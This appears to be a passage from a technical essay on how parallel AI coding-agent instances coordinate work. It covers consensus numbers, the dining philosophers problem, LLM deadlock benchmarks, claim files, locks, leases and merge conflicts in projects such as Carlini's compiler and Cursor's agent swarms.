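| Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Number in the file |
|---|---|---|
| reads 0 | | 0 |
| | reads 0 | 0 |
| writes 1 | | 1 |
| | writes 1 | 1 |

Both instances now have ticket 0, and both take bug A.

A cleverer deterministic program can't fix this. If the two instances alternate single steps, instance 2 reads each file right after instance 1 does and finds the same contents, and it repeats each of instance 1's writes in the same place. After every pair of steps they are in the same state again, as on Angluin's ring. *Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem* reports the same limit for identical processes that must proceed one at a time, and gives solutions that use random draws.

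Atomic addition isn't enough either if the operation doesn't return the number, because both instances could add one and then both read 2. Aspnes's *The Wait-Free Hierarchy* puts such a counter on the lowest level of a ranking of shared objects, one level below fetch-and-add.

The ranking comes from a 1991 paper by Herlihy, *Wait-Free Synchronization*. It measures how many processes an object can bring to agreement. Each process starts with a proposal, and all must finish with the same one. No process may have to wait for another, because the other might have halted. An object's *consensus number* is the largest number of processes for which it can do this, with the help of ordinary memory:

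| Consensus number | Objects |
|---|---|
| **1** | memory that processes can only read and write |
| **2** | fetch-and-add, test-and-set, queues, stacks |
| **2*m* − 2** | writing to *m* places in memory at once |
| **No limit** | compare-and-swap, a queue with a way to read the first item without removing it |

Two processes can agree on a proposal with a ticket counter. Each writes its proposal where the other can read it, then takes a ticket. The process with ticket 0 keeps its own proposal, and the process with ticket 1 adopts the other's. A third process that takes ticket 2 can't tell which of the others took ticket 0, and it can never find out if both have halted.

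*Compare-and-swap* has no such limit. It replaces a stored value only if that value is still the expected one, and returns the old value either way. Every process tries to replace an empty entry with its own proposal. The first one succeeds, and the others get the winner's proposal back.

Agreement requires every instance to settle on the same answer, so ranking objects by consensus number doesn't measure how well they divide work. A ticket counter has a consensus number of only 2, but it can give every instance a different ticket, no matter how many instances there are.

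### Identical philosophers at a table

Every instance uses the same ticket counter, but in the *dining philosophers problem*, posed by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, only two neighbours share each object. Several philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and can pick up only one at a time. If they all get hungry together, and each takes the left fork and keeps it while waiting for the right one, they reach a *deadlock*, in which everyone waits forever for a fork that a neighbour holds.

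*On the Advantages of Free Choice* (Lehmann and Rabin, 1981) proved that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to avoid deadlock among dining philosophers, who each need two forks to eat, if they are identical, start in the same state and share only the forks. This holds even if checking for a fork and picking it up is one atomic step. In the proof, the philosophers take one step each, in order around the table. If one reaches for its left fork, they all do. Each reaches for a different fork, so no one's step affects what another finds, and they all finish the round in the same state. No philosopher can hold two forks after a round, because then all of them would, and there are only as many forks as philosophers. So no one ever eats.

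Lehmann and Rabin's solution is a coin flip. A hungry philosopher does the following:

1. Flip a fair coin to choose left or right.
2. Wait until the fork on that side is free, then pick it up.
3. If the other fork is free, pick it up and eat. If not, put the first fork down and flip again.

Sooner or later, one philosopher draws left while the neighbour to the right draws right. Both then need the fork between them as their second fork, so whichever reaches for it first finds it free and eats. Lehmann and Rabin prove that the probability of deadlock is zero, even if an adversary decides who acts next and knows every past coin flip.

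The adversary can still starve all but one of the philosophers. To prevent this, Lehmann and Rabin add a rule of courtesy. Philosophers signal to their neighbours when they are hungry, and one who has eaten more recently than a hungry neighbour may not start with the fork they share. Every hungry philosopher then eventually eats, with probability one. Programs that need several shared files at once are seldom connected in a ring, and Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) show in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* that these algorithms can fail when the forks connect the philosophers in other patterns. They propose an algorithm based on random priorities.

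### Language models at the table

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave the problem to five instances of one model at a time. The instances acted simultaneously for up to 30 steps. Each received only the state of its two forks, its own hunger and its meals so far, then chose to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release or wait. If two reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered one got it. An episode counted as a deadlock if every fork was in use and nobody had two, or if the group ran out of time before everyone had eaten enough. Over 20 or 30 episodes each, the results were:

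| | Episodes ending in deadlock |
|---|---|
| **Random legal moves** | 13% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 25% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 55% |
| **Grok 4.1** | 70% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 77% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 90% |

No model beat random moves, although the samples are too small to separate GPT-5.2 from them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash instances had no deadlocks in 20 episodes when an extra paragraph in the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to grab the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to grab the left fork first. In a deadlock, every philosopher holds exactly one fork, so they must all hold the fork on the same side, which this rule makes unlikely. Telling the instances to think about what the others would do reduced the deadlock rate to 5%. Another prompt also reduced it to zero, but the reason is unclear because Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the prompt in one place as random waiting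 and in another as an uneven rule that makes philosopher 0 miss some meals.

Exchanging messages once before each move didn't help Gemini's instances, which still deadlocked 87% of the time, but with three exchanges they never deadlocked. Having ten philosophers at the table also reduced the deadlock rate to 10%, probably because ten forks are less likely to all be in use at once.

Philosophers can avoid deadlock and still not eat. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Hasan and BusiReddyGari had newer models take turns in a random order, five turns per philosopher. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17%, but its philosophers never ate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but its five philosophers together ate only about 2.6 meals per episode.

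### Claiming tasks with files

A coding agent usually has an easier problem than a dining philosopher, because it needs to claim only one task at a time. In Carlini's compiler project of February 2026, each of the 16 instances worked on its own copy of the code. No agent was in charge, and the instances could communicate only through the shared project. An instance usually chose the "next most obvious" problem, which would be a focal point for its copies too. Files that marked tasks as claimed, such as parse_if_statement.txt, stopped them from all doing the same one.

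The UT Austin course slides *Parallel subagents* describe the steps for claiming a task. The instance writes its name in the claim file, records the change in its own copy, fetches everyone else's changes and then sends its own to the shared copy. Git accepts a change only if it builds on the latest shared version. If two instances claim the same task at the same time, the first to send its change succeeds. The other has to fetch the new version, where the claim file contains a different name, and because of this conflict it chooses another task.

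The name inside the file matters because if two instances wrote identical files, git would merge them without reporting a conflict, and both instances could go on to do the same task. On a single machine, creating a folder is a simpler way to claim a task, because the operating system lets only one instance create a folder with a given name. The others get an error and look for another task.

After finishing a task, Carlini's instances merged their work into the shared code and deleted the claim file. Merge conflicts were still frequent, probably because different tasks can require changes to the same lines of code. Even so, the instances wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

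The project also divided up testing at random, with a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. Each instance kept the same random sample from run to run, so it could detect when its own change broke something. The samples differed between instances, so together they covered all the tests.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes a way for instances to claim tasks using only reads and writes. An instance writes its identifier next to a task, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its identifier is still there, it starts work. When two instances write at once, the software ensures that every copy of the document ends up with the same identifier. This gets around the impossibility proof by using identifiers and a timed wait, but the wait may be too short. By one of the paper's figures, 5% of updates take longer than 200 milliseconds to arrive, so two instances could each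 see their own identifier and start the same task. Across six small programming tasks, parallel work ranged from 21% faster to 39% slower than sequential work, partly because the parallel instances wrote more code.

### Locks that agents forget to release

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had less success with a shared file. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes an experiment in which agents of equal status used one file to check what the others were doing, claim a task and update their progress. A *lock*, which only one agent can hold at a time, was meant to stop two agents from taking the same task. But agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, tried to acquire it when they already had it, or changed the file without it.

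Even when the lock worked, Cursor's 20 agents got only as much done as two or three would have. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction *h* of its working time, a group of any size can do at most the work of 1/*h* agents. Cursor's result would fit agents that held the lock for a third to a half of their time. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting didn't help.

An ordinary program can take the lock, record the claim and release the lock within milliseconds, so the model never has to remember these steps. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which instances choose their next task from a shared list, and the software locks a file while it records each claim. These instances can also message each other.

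Cursor then tried removing the locks. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This is compare-and-swap applied to a whole file. It was simpler and more robust, but agents still avoided hard problems in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Cursor eventually stopped treating the agents as equals and had planner agents create tasks for worker agents, which didn't coordinate with each other.

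Rejected writes can also cause a loop in which two agents keep making each other's work outdated. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) prevents this by briefly reserving the file for an agent whose write has just failed. The agent also receives the new contents and a list of changes, so it can adapt its work. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that both waiting and starting over waste long, expensive model runs, and proposes repairing only the work that the conflict affects.

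### Claims that expire

If an instance crashes while holding a lock, every instance waiting for that lock is stuck. Herlihy gives this as a reason to use objects that never make one process wait for another. A ticket counter meets that condition, but it doesn't guarantee that the work gets done, because bug B stays unfixed if the instance with ticket 1 crashes.

A common remedy is a *lease*, a claim that expires unless its holder renews it. GitHub's *dibs*, a tool for coding agents that share a project, uses leases so nobody has to clean up after a crash. In Pugachev's system, other agents can take over a crashed agent's task after 120 seconds. pkg.go.dev's *cclock* (2026) documents the version that Claude Code uses to protect its own files. A process takes the lock by creating a folder, then keeps refreshing its timestamp. Another process may remove the folder and try to take the lock only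 if the timestamp is too old.

An expired lease doesn't show whether an instance has crashed or is just slow. If the lease lasts ten minutes and the instance spends twenty on a test, a second instance will start the same task. A longer lease makes this less likely, but leaves the task idle for longer after a crash. Carlini observes that Claude can't tell the time, so a separate program should renew the lease. But that program may keep renewing it while the model repeats the same steps without making progress, because a renewal shows only that the process is running.

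When a slow instance finishes, it may overwrite its replacement's work. Checking the file's version before each write prevents this, because the check shows that the file has changed since the slow instance read it. Several instances may also be waiting when a lease expires. An atomic claim lets only one of them take over, and the rest can try again after random delays.

### Work that no claim divides

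Claims stopped helping Carlini's 16 instances when they reached the Linux kernel, because a lock can make instances take turns on a task but can't split the task into parts. All 16 kept fixing the same bug. A single claim on "make the kernel compile" would have prevented that, but 15 instances would have waited while one worked.

Carlini's test program created those parts by giving each instance a random subset of the files. An instance could then switch some of its files back to GCC, the established compiler, to narrow down a fault. This worked for bugs that showed up in a single file, but some pairs of files worked separately and failed together. Random subsets often miss such pairs, because an instance that tests a random tenth of the files has about a 1% chance of including a particular pair. The project needed a further search for these pairs after the single-file bugs were fixed.

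Claims also fail when two instances give the same job different names. For example, a claim on parse_if_statement.txt doesn't block one on if_statement_parser.txt. Cursor had a larger version of this problem when planners that were unaware of each other designed the same component twice. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compared an old and a new system for running many agents on one project, which was to rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language. The new system required planners to make sure that each question was decided in only one part of the project, and it produced nine.

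The old run had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Lin's team paused it in its second hour, while the new one had fewer than a thousand in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file, which had 7,771 conflicts. The new system gave merge conflicts to a neutral agent, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. When a file grew too large, the system also blocked changes to it until another agent had split it up. Cursor made these changes together, so the comparison can't show how much each one helped.
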